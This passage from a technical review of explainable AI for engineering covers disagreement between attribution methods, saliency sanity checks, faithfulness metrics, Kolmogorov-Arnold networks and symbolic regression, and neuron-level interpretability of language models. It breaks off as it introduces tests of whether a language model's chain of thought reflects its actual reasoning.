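Methods that make different assumptions will sometimes disagree. *XALIGN* (2026) found that TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME sometimes disagreed even on whether a given range of an input raised or lowered the output. It suggests treating disagreement as a warning that the model is behaving in a complicated way there, and agreement as a sign of a robust explanation. The advice about disagreement seems better than the advice about agreement, because for the pump, SHAP values and partial dependence both give 4 for heat and 5 for vibration, whether the model is f or g.

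The same attribution method can also give different results for different models, even when the models make the same prediction. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then kept only the cases in which all five gave the same yes-or-no answer. For each pair of models, Thackshanaramana measured how closely SHAP's rankings of the inputs agreed, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the regression.

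Thackshanaramana's explanation is that trees can learn joint effects such as 4TV, while a linear model has to spread them over the separate inputs. This is probably only part of the reason, because the trees and the regression were also explained with different versions of SHAP. When the comparison was repeated with LIME on five of the datasets, the gap between the two averages shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. But two neural networks can't differ in that way, and 34.4% of the comparisons between them were also below 0.5.

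Attributions that differ between models can still be faithful, since two models can reach the same answer by different routes. But "vibration matters most" describes only one trained model. A plant that chose another, equally accurate model might have sent its technician to a different sensor.

### Networks trained on random labels

A saliency map is an attribution for an image, drawn as a picture in which the important pixels stand out. Many saliency maps use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They shuffled the labels on a set of handwritten digits, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. On new digits it did no better than guessing.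 They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradient maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients, still highlighted most of the digit. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual one, many of the attributions switched between positive and negative, but the shape of the digit remained so clear that an analyst could have taken the map for a genuine explanation. The shape stayed clear because the method multiplies each pixel's total by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black background gets zero whatever the network has learned, and the digit stands out. In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and the Guided Backpropagation maps did not change. The maps looked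 much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the test by showing that the results of randomising a network depend on the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right one and passed. A picture of a single digit contains little else to highlight, so a method that fails on digits will not necessarily fail on other tasks.

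The problem also appears in recent work. *FedXCrop* (2026) reports the random-weights test on a network that detects crop diseases. After the last layer was randomised, maps from the widely used Grad-CAM method had a correlation of only 0.39 with the originals. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the correlation was 0.75, and it was 0.81 after the next block of layers was randomised. SmoothGrad was also better than Grad-CAM at pointing to the diseased spots, probably partly because the spots were visually striking. That would make its maps look right to a plant expert even if the network had ignored the disease.

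### Measuring faithfulness

Looking at an explanation is a poor way to test it, so researchers delete the inputs it ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do RUL explanations hold up?* for networks that predict how many more cycles a jet engine will run. Their data were NASA simulations of engines wearing out, with 30 cycles of sensor readings for each prediction and a cap of 125 cycles on the predicted life. Deleting the 20% of readings ranked highest by Integrated Gradients changed the prediction by about 36 cycles. The figure was 35 for occlusion, which blanks out small patches of the readings in turn, but only 13 for attention weights, which some neural networks compute as they run and engineers often display as explanations. Nguyen and colleagues write that a heatmap is not a diagnosis if deleting the readings it highlights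 hardly changes the prediction.

The comparison somewhat favors the winning methods. The attention weights came from a different network, and the test deletes readings by setting them to zero, which is also how occlusion works and where Integrated Gradients starts. Nguyen and colleagues also did not delete readings at random to see how far that alone would move the prediction. Studies should routinely include this check, as *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) does for vibration signals.

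Their results on stability are more worrying. Adding a little noise to the readings left the rankings almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.98 for all three methods. But when they retrained the network from a different random start, the rankings for the same 40 engines correlated at only 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. A plant that retrained its model every year could get a different explanation of its output for the same readings, and a noise test would not detect this.

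Other measurements show how much faithfulness depends on the data and the model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored faithfulness over many models of similar accuracy. The rank correlations were 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on housing data, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine data. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that explanations tended to be less faithful when the model's prediction was wrong, especially with LIME. This is a problem for accident investigators, who mostly deal with such cases.

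These scores have no agreed definition of faithfulness behind them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that published measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Some measures are also very easy to pass. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which covers energy systems, scores the fidelity of SHAP by how closely the attributions and the baseline add up to the model's output. If the output is 9 above the baseline, attributing 4 to heat and 5 to vibration gets a perfect score, and so does attributing all 9 to heat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods built to add up pass such a test trivially.

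Deletion tests can be hard to interpret as well. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) removed the top 3 inputs from one tree model, then the top 82, and got a score of about 0.62 both times. Perhaps the model's predictions depended almost entirely on the top three inputs, or perhaps the test could not distinguish good rankings from bad ones. A supplier who offers a faithfulness score should therefore name the measure and also give the score for a random ranking.

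Palar and colleagues still recommend SHAP and similar methods for engineering diagnostics, because they are easy to apply to any model and give a useful score for each input. This argument is reasonable for a developer looking for faults in a model, who can run another experiment if a score is misleading, but it is weaker for an operator with one alarm and little time. Palar and colleagues also want engineers to report the uncertainty of each score, for example by recalculating it on resampled data, since a number alone can look more precise than it is.

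### From an influential input to a physical cause

Even a perfectly faithful attribution explains only the model's output, but it can easily be mistaken for an explanation of the machine's fault. In *Integrating Explainable AI into Two-Tier ML Models*, Kadripathi, Perrusquia and colleagues explained a model that detects faults in aircraft landing gear. For one failing hydraulic pump, SHAP showed that a fluid temperature about 15% above normal had added 0.12 to the model's predicted probability of a fault, and a slight drop in pump speed 0.08. LIME highlighted the same two readings. Kadripathi and colleagues concluded that such explanations let engineers identify "exact root causes".

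The attributions do not support that, because the model could give the same output and attributions whether hot fluid damaged the pump, the failing pump heated the fluid, or a fault elsewhere did both. The remedies differ, since better cooling would protect a pump from hot fluid but would not mend a worn one. Kadripathi and colleagues did not test the attributions against the actual faults, although they could have, because they had put those faults into the simulation that produced their data.

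Inferences like this are sometimes right. *CARLE* (2025) predicts the remaining life of bearings, and SHAP and LIME showed that the variability of the vibration had the most influence on its predictions early in a bearing's decline. The paper links this to small surface defects on the track where the balls or rollers run. That explanation is physically sound, but it came from the researchers' knowledge of bearings. A loose sensor could also make the signal more variable and produce the same attribution.

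Physics can provide a firmer check. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) points out that an attribution map has no theoretical value to compare it with, so an expert usually has to judge by eye whether it makes physical sense. But engineers can use a bearing's dimensions and speed to calculate the frequencies at which it vibrates when damaged. If a model relies on exactly those frequencies, it has probably learned a real sign of the fault. To find out why the bearing wore, someone still has to open the pump, or change one condition at a time and see whether the fault comes back.

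## Models that can be read directly

The two pump models f = 2T + 3V + 4TV and g = 4T + 5V have the same attributions for a hot, vibrating pump, but anyone who can read the formulas can tell them apart and work out what each would output if the vibration stopped. The hard part is finding a formula, or an equally plain model, that is short enough to read and accurate enough to use.

### Trees and sums of curves

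A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and the answers lead to a leaf that holds the output. The alarm from f sounds at a score of 3 or more, which happens exactly when the pump vibrates, so a tree can reproduce it with the single question "Is the pump vibrating?" The alarm from g also sounds when the pump is hot but not vibrating, so its tree needs a second question, about temperature. An engineer can see from the first tree that overheating alone will never set off the alarm, and can reject the model before any pump overheats.

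Software usually builds a decision tree by finding the question that best separates the training records, then the best question for each of the resulting groups, and so on. It does not revise earlier questions, so a few changed records can alter the first question and everything below it.

Reproducing the score takes a bigger tree than reproducing the alarm. The four possible scores from f need four leaves, and each further on/off input can double the number of leaves. In *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) count small trees as interpretable and deep ones as difficult, with no sharp line between them, and add that how interpretable a tree is depends on the reader's knowledge. A single path through a deep tree may still be short enough to follow, although it can include conditions that don't affect the output.

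An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

output = b + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₙ(xₙ)

An engineer can plot each curve, see how much any reading contributes, and check that the curve for temperature rises where physics requires it to. But an additive model cannot represent one input changing the effect of another. The best additive approximation to f is −1 + 4T + 5V, the same line that LIME fits when all four states count equally, and it is wrong by 1 in every state.

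Explainable boosting machines are additive models that make up for some of this. The training procedure cycles through the inputs many times, fitting a tiny tree on one input at a time to part of the remaining error. It then adds up the thousands of trees for each input to form one curve. The model can also include a limited number of terms for pairs of inputs, each of which a person can read as a coloured map. A term for heat and vibration would let the model reproduce f exactly.

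Correlated sensors are a problem here, as they are for SHAP. If heat and vibration have always occurred together, 9V and 4T + 5V fit the records equally well, and which one the engineer sees depends on the training procedure.

### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data, built from operations the user chooses, such as addition, powers and logarithms. One long-established method, genetic programming, maintains a collection of candidate formulas, randomly alters and recombines them, and keeps the best. Longer formulas can nearly always fit the training records more closely, so the search also has to favor short ones. Some searches treat accuracy and simplicity as separate goals and return a range of formulas, from short and rough to long and precise, so an engineer can decide whether an extra term improves accuracy enough to include it.

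With a formula, unlike a plot, an engineer can check whether the units agree, what the formula predicts at zero flow, and whether an input in a denominator could make the output grow without bound.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *KAN* that symbolic regression is brittle because it tends either to find the formula or to produce nothing useful. They propose first learning smooth curves, as a neural network would, and then turning them into formulas.

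### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

The idea comes from a theorem that the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold established in the 1950s. Any continuous function of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, can be built from one-variable functions and addition:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φₖ(φₖ₁(x₁) + φₖ₂(x₂) + … + φₖₙ(xₙ))

The outer sum runs over k from 1 to 2n + 1. For each k, every input goes through its own function φ, the results are added, and the total goes through another function Φ. A pump model with three readings would have seven terms, with 21 inner functions and seven outer ones.

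Even multiplication can be written using only sums, differences and squaring, which is a function of one variable: TV = ¼(T + V)² − ¼(T − V)².

The theorem has limited practical use because the one-variable functions it supplies can be jagged or even fractal, and a training procedure may be unable to learn them. Liu and colleagues therefore dropped the fixed form with 2n + 1 terms and let a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) have any number of layers of any width. They assume that most functions in science are smooth and have a fairly simple structure. The theorem inspired KANs but does not guarantee that a small, smooth one exists for a given problem.

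In an ordinary neural network, each connection multiplies a signal by a number and each node applies a fixed function. In a KAN, each connection has its own learnable curve and the nodes only add. The curve is

φ(x) = w₁ × x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) + w₂ × [c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + …]

The first part is a fixed smooth function. The second is a spline, a sum of bump-shaped pieces B, each covering only a few neighbouring intervals of a grid. Training adjusts the two weights and the heights c of the pieces, so it can reshape one stretch of the curve without changing the rest. A finer grid captures more detail but can overfit. With 15 curves and 1,000 training samples, there would be as many adjustable numbers as samples at about 67 intervals. Liu and colleagues expected the best results there, but found them at around 50.

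### From fifteen splines to one equation

Liu and colleagues demonstrate the conversion on samples from a known function, exp(sin(πx) + y²). The network starts with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, so ten curves lead into the hidden nodes and five lead out.

Training minimises the prediction error plus λ(L + S), where λ sets the strength of two penalties. L is the sum of every curve's average output size, and penalising it pushes useless curves towards zero. S is an entropy, −Σ r log r, where r is a curve's average output size divided by the total for its layer. S is low when a few curves account for nearly all of that total.

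After training, four of the five hidden nodes contribute almost nothing. Pruning keeps a node only if its largest incoming and largest outgoing curves both exceed a threshold, 0.01 by default, which leaves one hidden node with three curves. The curve from x looks like a wave, the curve from y like a parabola, and the curve to the output like an exponential.

The next step replaces each spline with a formula. For every function h in a library, the software fits c × h(ax + b) + d to sampled points on the curve, trying a grid of values for a and b and calculating c and d by linear regression. The user can accept the best fit or choose a function by eye. Here the choices are a sine, a square and an exponential. Training then resumes on the remaining numbers until the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, and the result is

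1.0 × exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x))

A person can now calculate the network's output by hand. For x = 0.5 and y = 1, the sine and the square are both about 1, so the output is about exp(2), or 7.4. The formula also shows that the output is never negative and repeats every two units of x, which a list of attributions would not reveal.

This is close to the best possible case because the samples had no noise, an exact short formula existed, and the library contained all three functions. With sensor readings from a plant, the error would never fall to the computer's precision, so the engineer couldn't use that as a sign that the formula was right.

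Zhou, Li and colleagues apply the same stages to electrical systems in *A Glass-Box Deep-Learning Method for Electrical Energy System Modeling* (2024). They write that the simplified network "easily decouples the causal relationships" between inputs and outputs. This claim is too strong, because pruning shows only which inputs the model uses. They also observe that an ordinary neural network can be written as an equation, but one with far too many parameters to interpret. An equation alone therefore doesn't make a model readable.

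### Formulas that obey physical law

Engineers often know some properties of the right answer before they have any data, and can build these into a model. *Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Finite Element Model Updating* (Abdolazizi, Linka and Cyron, 2026) does this for rubber-like materials. Its networks learn the strain energy, which is the energy a material stores when it deforms, and the stress follows from how steeply this energy rises with deformation. The energy must be zero when the material is unstretched and must not change when the specimen rotates without deforming. It must also satisfy a convexity condition that rules out certain physical instabilities. An unconstrained network might satisfy these conditions where it had data and violate them elsewhere.

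Abdolazizi and colleagues use only inputs that rotation does not change, and subtract the network's output for the unstretched material so that the energy starts at zero. To meet the convexity condition, they restrict every curve in the KAN to shapes that never fall and never bend downwards. Adding such curves together, or feeding one into another, preserves both properties, so the whole network has them. They then replace the splines with functions from a library that contains only functions with the same properties, and do not allow negative values for the multipliers that could turn a function upside down or reverse it. The final formula therefore keeps both properties, and a reader can verify this piece by piece.

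The pruning and the formulas make the model readable. The constraints alone would not be enough. Abdolazizi and colleagues describe even a constrained neural network as a black box, because its parameters have no physical meaning.

The networks reproduced the measured displacements of natural rubber sheets with holes, with median errors of 1–2%. They also worked for a hole pattern left out of training. The formulas matched the networks on the training data.

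A formula can obey all these laws and still describe the material incorrectly. If a test only pulls the edges of a sheet by known distances, doubling the energy everywhere doubles the forces but leaves the displacements unchanged. A formula fitted to displacements alone could therefore give a stiffness that is wrong by any factor, which is why the rubber networks were also fitted to the measured force. Mistakes in simulating the experiment can also affect the formula. The cameras lose data near the edges of a specimen, and if the simulation left out that strip, the fitting would compensate by making the rubber stiffer.

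### Where readability is lost

Size is the most obvious problem. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, trained KANs on four scientific and engineering datasets. The KAN for concrete strength had 13 inputs and 32 hidden nodes, and therefore 448 curves. They point out that the overall expression can be cumbersome even if every curve has a short formula.

Following one path through such a model may not explain much. In one power-plant model, warming the air by four degrees reduced the predicted output by 6.25 megawatts, but the path through a single hidden node accounted for only 0.92 megawatts of that fall. About 85% of the effect came through other paths.

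A short formula can also contain parts that have no physical meaning. In one model of concrete strength, the path with the most influence on how strength changes with age applies sines or cosines to the logarithm of age. Concrete does not strengthen in cycles, so a reader would be wrong to take these waves as a discovery about the material. Over the ages in the data, they combine with a straight line to give a curve that rises more and more slowly, as it should, but Bagrow and Bongard warn that nothing keeps it rising beyond those ages.

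A model that can be read directly may still have obscure inputs. For concrete, Bagrow and Bongard supplied the ratio of water to cement, which engineers already use to predict strength. Their model of superconductors takes "valence entropy" as an input, which is harder to relate to anything a person could adjust. Trees and additive models have the same weakness when their inputs are engineered features, such as mixtures of many sensor readings produced by data compression. If component 3 is such a mixture, an engineer can easily follow the rule "if component 3 is above 0.7, raise the alarm", but will find it almost impossible to judge whether the rule makes sense.

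Replacing a KAN's spline with a formula can cause a further loss, because the spline may have a shape that no simple formula fits. Bagrow and Bongard measured the share of influential curves that a sum of one, two or three library functions could match closely. At the looser of their two tolerances, a match must account for at least 99% of a curve's variation. They also tested their own version, S2KAN, in which each connection combines library functions with a spline during training and a penalty switches off terms not worth keeping. The table gives the median share at the looser tolerance.

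| Data | Standard KAN, one function | Standard KAN, up to three | S2KAN, one function | S2KAN, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-wing noise | 14.3% | 59.6% | 33.3% | 91.3% |
| Concrete strength | 26.2% | 83.2% | 82.1% | 94.4% |
| Power-plant output | 12.8% | 74.5% | 50.0% | 92.9% |
| Superconductor temperature | 3.3% | 33.9% | 25.0% | 65.9% |

The usual conversion replaces each curve with one library function. On these data, that would noticeably change the shape of roughly three-quarters or more of the curves in a standard KAN. At the stricter tolerance, the median share of curves that one function could match was zero for three of the four datasets. S2KAN does much better, partly because it is trained with the same functions that the test uses, which Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge can favour a network in the score.

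### Different runs, different formulas

An engineer who converts the same KAN to a formula twice may get two different formulas. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trace the problem to fitting each curve separately. Several functions can look nearly identical over a limited range. For example, a cosine near its peak is hard to distinguish from an upside-down parabola, and a different random start can change which one is chosen. Replacing a curve with a function also changes the inputs to later curves, so an error that is small in one curve can become large at the output.

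Sovrano and colleagues tested this on ten physics formulas, with 25 functions in the library and up to 2,000 training samples per formula. They varied the network's width, the penalty strength and the number of pruning rounds, and separately varied the random seed. One target was the kinetic energy of a body moving in three dimensions. With the usual conversion, the squared error on test data averaged 1,310 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210, so at least one run must have been far worse than another.

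Their remedy is to test each candidate function inside the network. The procedure takes the most influential remaining curve, replaces it with one candidate, briefly retrains the whole network, and records the error. After trying all the candidates, it keeps the one with the lowest error and moves on to the next curve. For kinetic energy, this cut the average error to 0.74. For the law that friction equals a coefficient times the force pressing two surfaces together, the median error across settings fell from 9.49 to 0.033. That law is a single multiplication, and the usual conversion had done badly on it even though these networks contained special nodes for multiplying.

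The remedy is slow. Each curve has 25 candidates and each candidate takes 100 training steps, so one curve takes 2,500 steps and the 448 curves of the concrete network would take more than a million. On three of the ten formulas, the best results came instead from applying the usual conversion to a network that used a different kind of curve in place of splines.

Sovrano and colleagues mainly measured prediction error. They judged whether the formulas themselves agreed only by inspection, and left a proper measure of agreement to future work. Their results therefore show that the usual conversion is unreliable, but not how often two accurate conversions would give an engineer different equations.

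Some disagreement is unavoidable, because the curves in a KAN are not unique. In the small network for exp(sin(πx) + y²), training could double both inner curves and halve their sum before applying the exponential, leaving every prediction unchanged. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) proves that this freedom of scale remains even if all the curves are centred on zero. It also proves that, for a single hidden node, the curves are unique apart from scale and shifts under certain conditions, including that the outer curve only rises or only falls. The small network meets those conditions, which makes it an unusually easy case.

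With more hidden nodes, two networks can learn different kinds of curves for the same formula. The product TV equals ¼(T + V)² − ¼(T − V)² and also ½(T + V)² − ½(T² + V²). One network could learn the first version and another the second, and an engineer looking at their curves would see two different mechanisms. Algebra would show they are the same, so it is safer to compare the simplified formulas than the curves. When the data are noisy, the formulas may differ even after simplification, and the disagreement is likely to be greatest outside the range of the training data. A sensible check before relying on the equation would be to convert the network several times and compare the predictions outside that range.

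### Whether readability costs accuracy

Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues argue that each problem requires a minimum model complexity to reach a given accuracy. A readable model is good enough, and a better choice than a complicated one, if that minimum is low, but it will be inaccurate if the minimum is high. This is reasonable, but nobody knows the minimum in advance, and failing to find a good simple model does not prove that there isn't one.

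The four datasets that Bagrow and Bongard used give some idea of how much accuracy is lost. R² is the share of the variation in the test data that a model accounts for, and the figures are medians over 30 training runs.

| Data | R², standard KAN | R², S2KAN | Curves in standard KAN | Curves in S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-wing noise | 0.911 | 0.912 | 30 | 26 |
| Concrete strength | 0.915 | 0.894 | 448 | 61 |
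| Power-plant output | 0.932 | 0.937 | 25 | 16 |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.696 | 0.682 | 30 | 16 |

The more readable networks were no less accurate on two of the datasets and slightly less accurate on the other two. For concrete, the typical error rose from 4.90 to 5.27 megapascals. The S2KANs for concrete and the power plant usually had no splines left, so removing the splines reduced accuracy for concrete but not for the power plant. The comparison measures how much accuracy a KAN loses when it is made more readable. It includes only KANs, so it doesn't show how either kind would compare with a large collection of boosted trees, which is often the strongest competitor on data of this kind.

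The concrete models also show why a small difference in accuracy may matter less than whether predictions are physically plausible. Concrete normally gains strength as it cures. When Bagrow and Bongard varied only the age in 181 recipes, the standard KAN predicted a loss of more than 1 megapascal at some point for 63.5% of them, against 8.8% for the slightly less accurate S2KAN. S2KAN's advantage may be due as much to its different training objective and smaller size as to its readable functions, since the comparison does not separate these factors.

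The drawback was much clearer in a simulated food chain of three species whose populations vary chaotically. At the same penalty setting as in the table, S2KAN's error in predicting the next step was about five times that of the standard KAN. More seriously, the median S2KAN was no longer chaotic, so two nearly identical starting states did not drift apart as they do in the real equations. A weaker penalty largely restored the chaos, but with about twice as many adjustable numbers. On another chaotic system, from optics, S2KAN cut the error by more than three-quarters with 60% fewer adjustable numbers. An engineer who intends to run a model forward for many steps should therefore test it that way, because good one-step predictions are weak evidence about its long-run behavior.

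Evidence that KANs are more accurate than ordinary networks is also limited. Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that KANs were more accurate on small scientific problems, but in some comparisons they chose the KAN's shape to suit a formula they already knew. On nuclear data, Panczyk and colleagues found the two about equally accurate when the models had few outputs. The KAN's formulas lost a little accuracy on some datasets and gained accuracy on others.

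The choice of model also depends on the amount of data. Abdolazizi and colleagues cite a comparison of two networks for modelling materials, one flexible and one restricted to a readable library of terms. The flexible network did best when cameras had recorded displacements across the whole specimen, and the readable one was more reliable when measurements were sparse. Pump faults are a different problem, but a plant with only a handful of recorded failures is surely closer to the sparse case.

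## Reading the inner workings of large neural networks

A KAN with 448 curves is too cumbersome to read as one equation, and a language model has billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers are still trying out language models. Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, cites projects that use them to recognise disturbances in a plant's normal operation and to assist people at a reactor simulator. Nobody could redo such a model's calculation by hand, so it fails Panczyk and colleagues' test of interpretability. People might still learn enough about how it works to predict what it will do in a new situation.

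Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace it back well before today's language models. In 2014, researchers visualised what an image network had learned and found that its early layers detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Others examined text networks by hand and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Researchers now usually find meaningful parts of a network, trace how they connect, and then change one to see whether the output changes as expected.

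### Finding a circuit and testing it

The pump model is small enough to show all three steps. Suppose a network computes f = 2T + 3V + 4TV using one hidden neuron, a unit between the inputs and the output. The neuron's value, called its activation, is h = max(0, T + V − 1), which is 1 if the pump is hot and vibrating and 0 otherwise. The score is 2T + 3V + 4h.

An analyst without the formula would run the network on many readings, see when h is active, and label it "hot and vibrating together". The analyst would then trace the circuit, which is short here. Both readings feed h, and h adds 4 to the score. Finally, the analyst would force h to 0. The score for this morning's pump would fall from 9 to 5, and the scores for the other three states would stay the same. If the analyst had labelled h "vibration", they would have expected the score for a cool, vibrating pump to fall too, and the test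 would have shown that the label was wrong. The model g = 4T + 5V does not need such a neuron, so looking inside distinguishes two models whose SHAP values for this pump are identical.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes how a language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Attention layers move information between tokens, and blocks of neurons add their own updates. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. Each neuron always adds the same pattern of numbers, scaled by its activation. An analyst can therefore study both which texts activate a neuron and which outputs its pattern makes more likely.

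For years, studying the texts that activated neurons gave discouraging results because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, argued that the neuron is therefore not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

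If that is right, the analyst has to separate the patterns first, usually with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns to rebuild the activations x as a sum of features:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, each f is how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error in x̂ and the total of the f's, so only a few features are active for any one token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and found features that people could interpret. The drawback is that the analyst studies an approximation of the network. According to Barez and colleagues, known problems include duplicated features and features that change when training starts from a different random seed.

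*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders, and even tests that interfere with a network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as did the saliency maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. An engineer should therefore compare an account of a circuit with results from random neurons or a random network before believing it.

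### Whether single neurons can be read

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argued that researchers had misread the evidence against neurons as interpretable units, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image network, had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and could then easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. This suggests that the architecture engineers choose for a perception network affects how easily they can interpret it.

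Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and thinks many neurons only seem to have unrelated jobs because they add related ones during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

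*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

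Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as one job. An analyst would call the "John" neuron mixed when judging it by the texts that activate it, but clean when judging it by what it contributes. Cammarata concedes that the 90% depends on where one sets such thresholds, and calls the whole argument a working hypothesis. The two figures also measure different things, since 90% is a share of neurons and 1% is a share of occasions. Still, both are evidence against the 2023 view that neurons are the wrong units to analyze. So is *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that neurons represent a model's activity as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do.

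### How much a person would have to read

Cammarata and four colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested the idea more strictly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, known as experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts each token used, the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%.

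AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each one. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because most random text has nothing to do with a specific topic such as the Titanic. A harder test removed a neuron and substituted values simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage, so the descriptions captured much of what the neurons did, but not all. Tigges and colleagues add that some neurons really are polysemantic.

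A small rise in average loss may hide large errors on rare text, such as an emergency procedure that makes up a tiny part of the test data. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that people took up this research partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions checked on ordinary text are weak evidence about such situations, just as a pump model's good score on past records is weak evidence about rare faults.

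The number of neurons is another obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one neuron label per second, reading the labels for a single token in the largest model would take more than three days. Even if every label were right, the reader would still have to work out how the neurons combine. An engineer can understand any part of such a network that seems worth the effort, but can't follow the whole calculation.

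Understanding part of a model can be enough to catch something that tests of its answers would miss. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. Plant operators who had tried to make an assistant forget a withdrawn procedure would want to know whether the knowledge had been removed or only hidden. However, the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

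Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, take an engineering approach to large networks and do not require a complete interpretation. In one of their examples, a network compresses video of a swinging pendulum into two numbers, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. Symbolic regression can then search for a short equation that describes how those numbers evolve. An engineer could read the equation and compare it with the physics of pendulums, but the part of the network that turns pixels into an angle would remain a black box. The equation would not reveal whether a reflection in the video had shifted the network's estimate of the angle.

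Vinuesa and colleagues want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", but they accept that a model may stay opaque and still give explanations good enough for the purpose. They rely mostly on SHAP, causal analysis and symbolic regression, and say little about circuits. They also warn that explanations can be illusory, especially those that mimic human reasoning, which is the kind language models produce.

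### The reasons a language model gives

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this reasoning reliably reflected what produced the answer, an operator could read in plain words why the model gave it, without needing attributions. Researchers commonly test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

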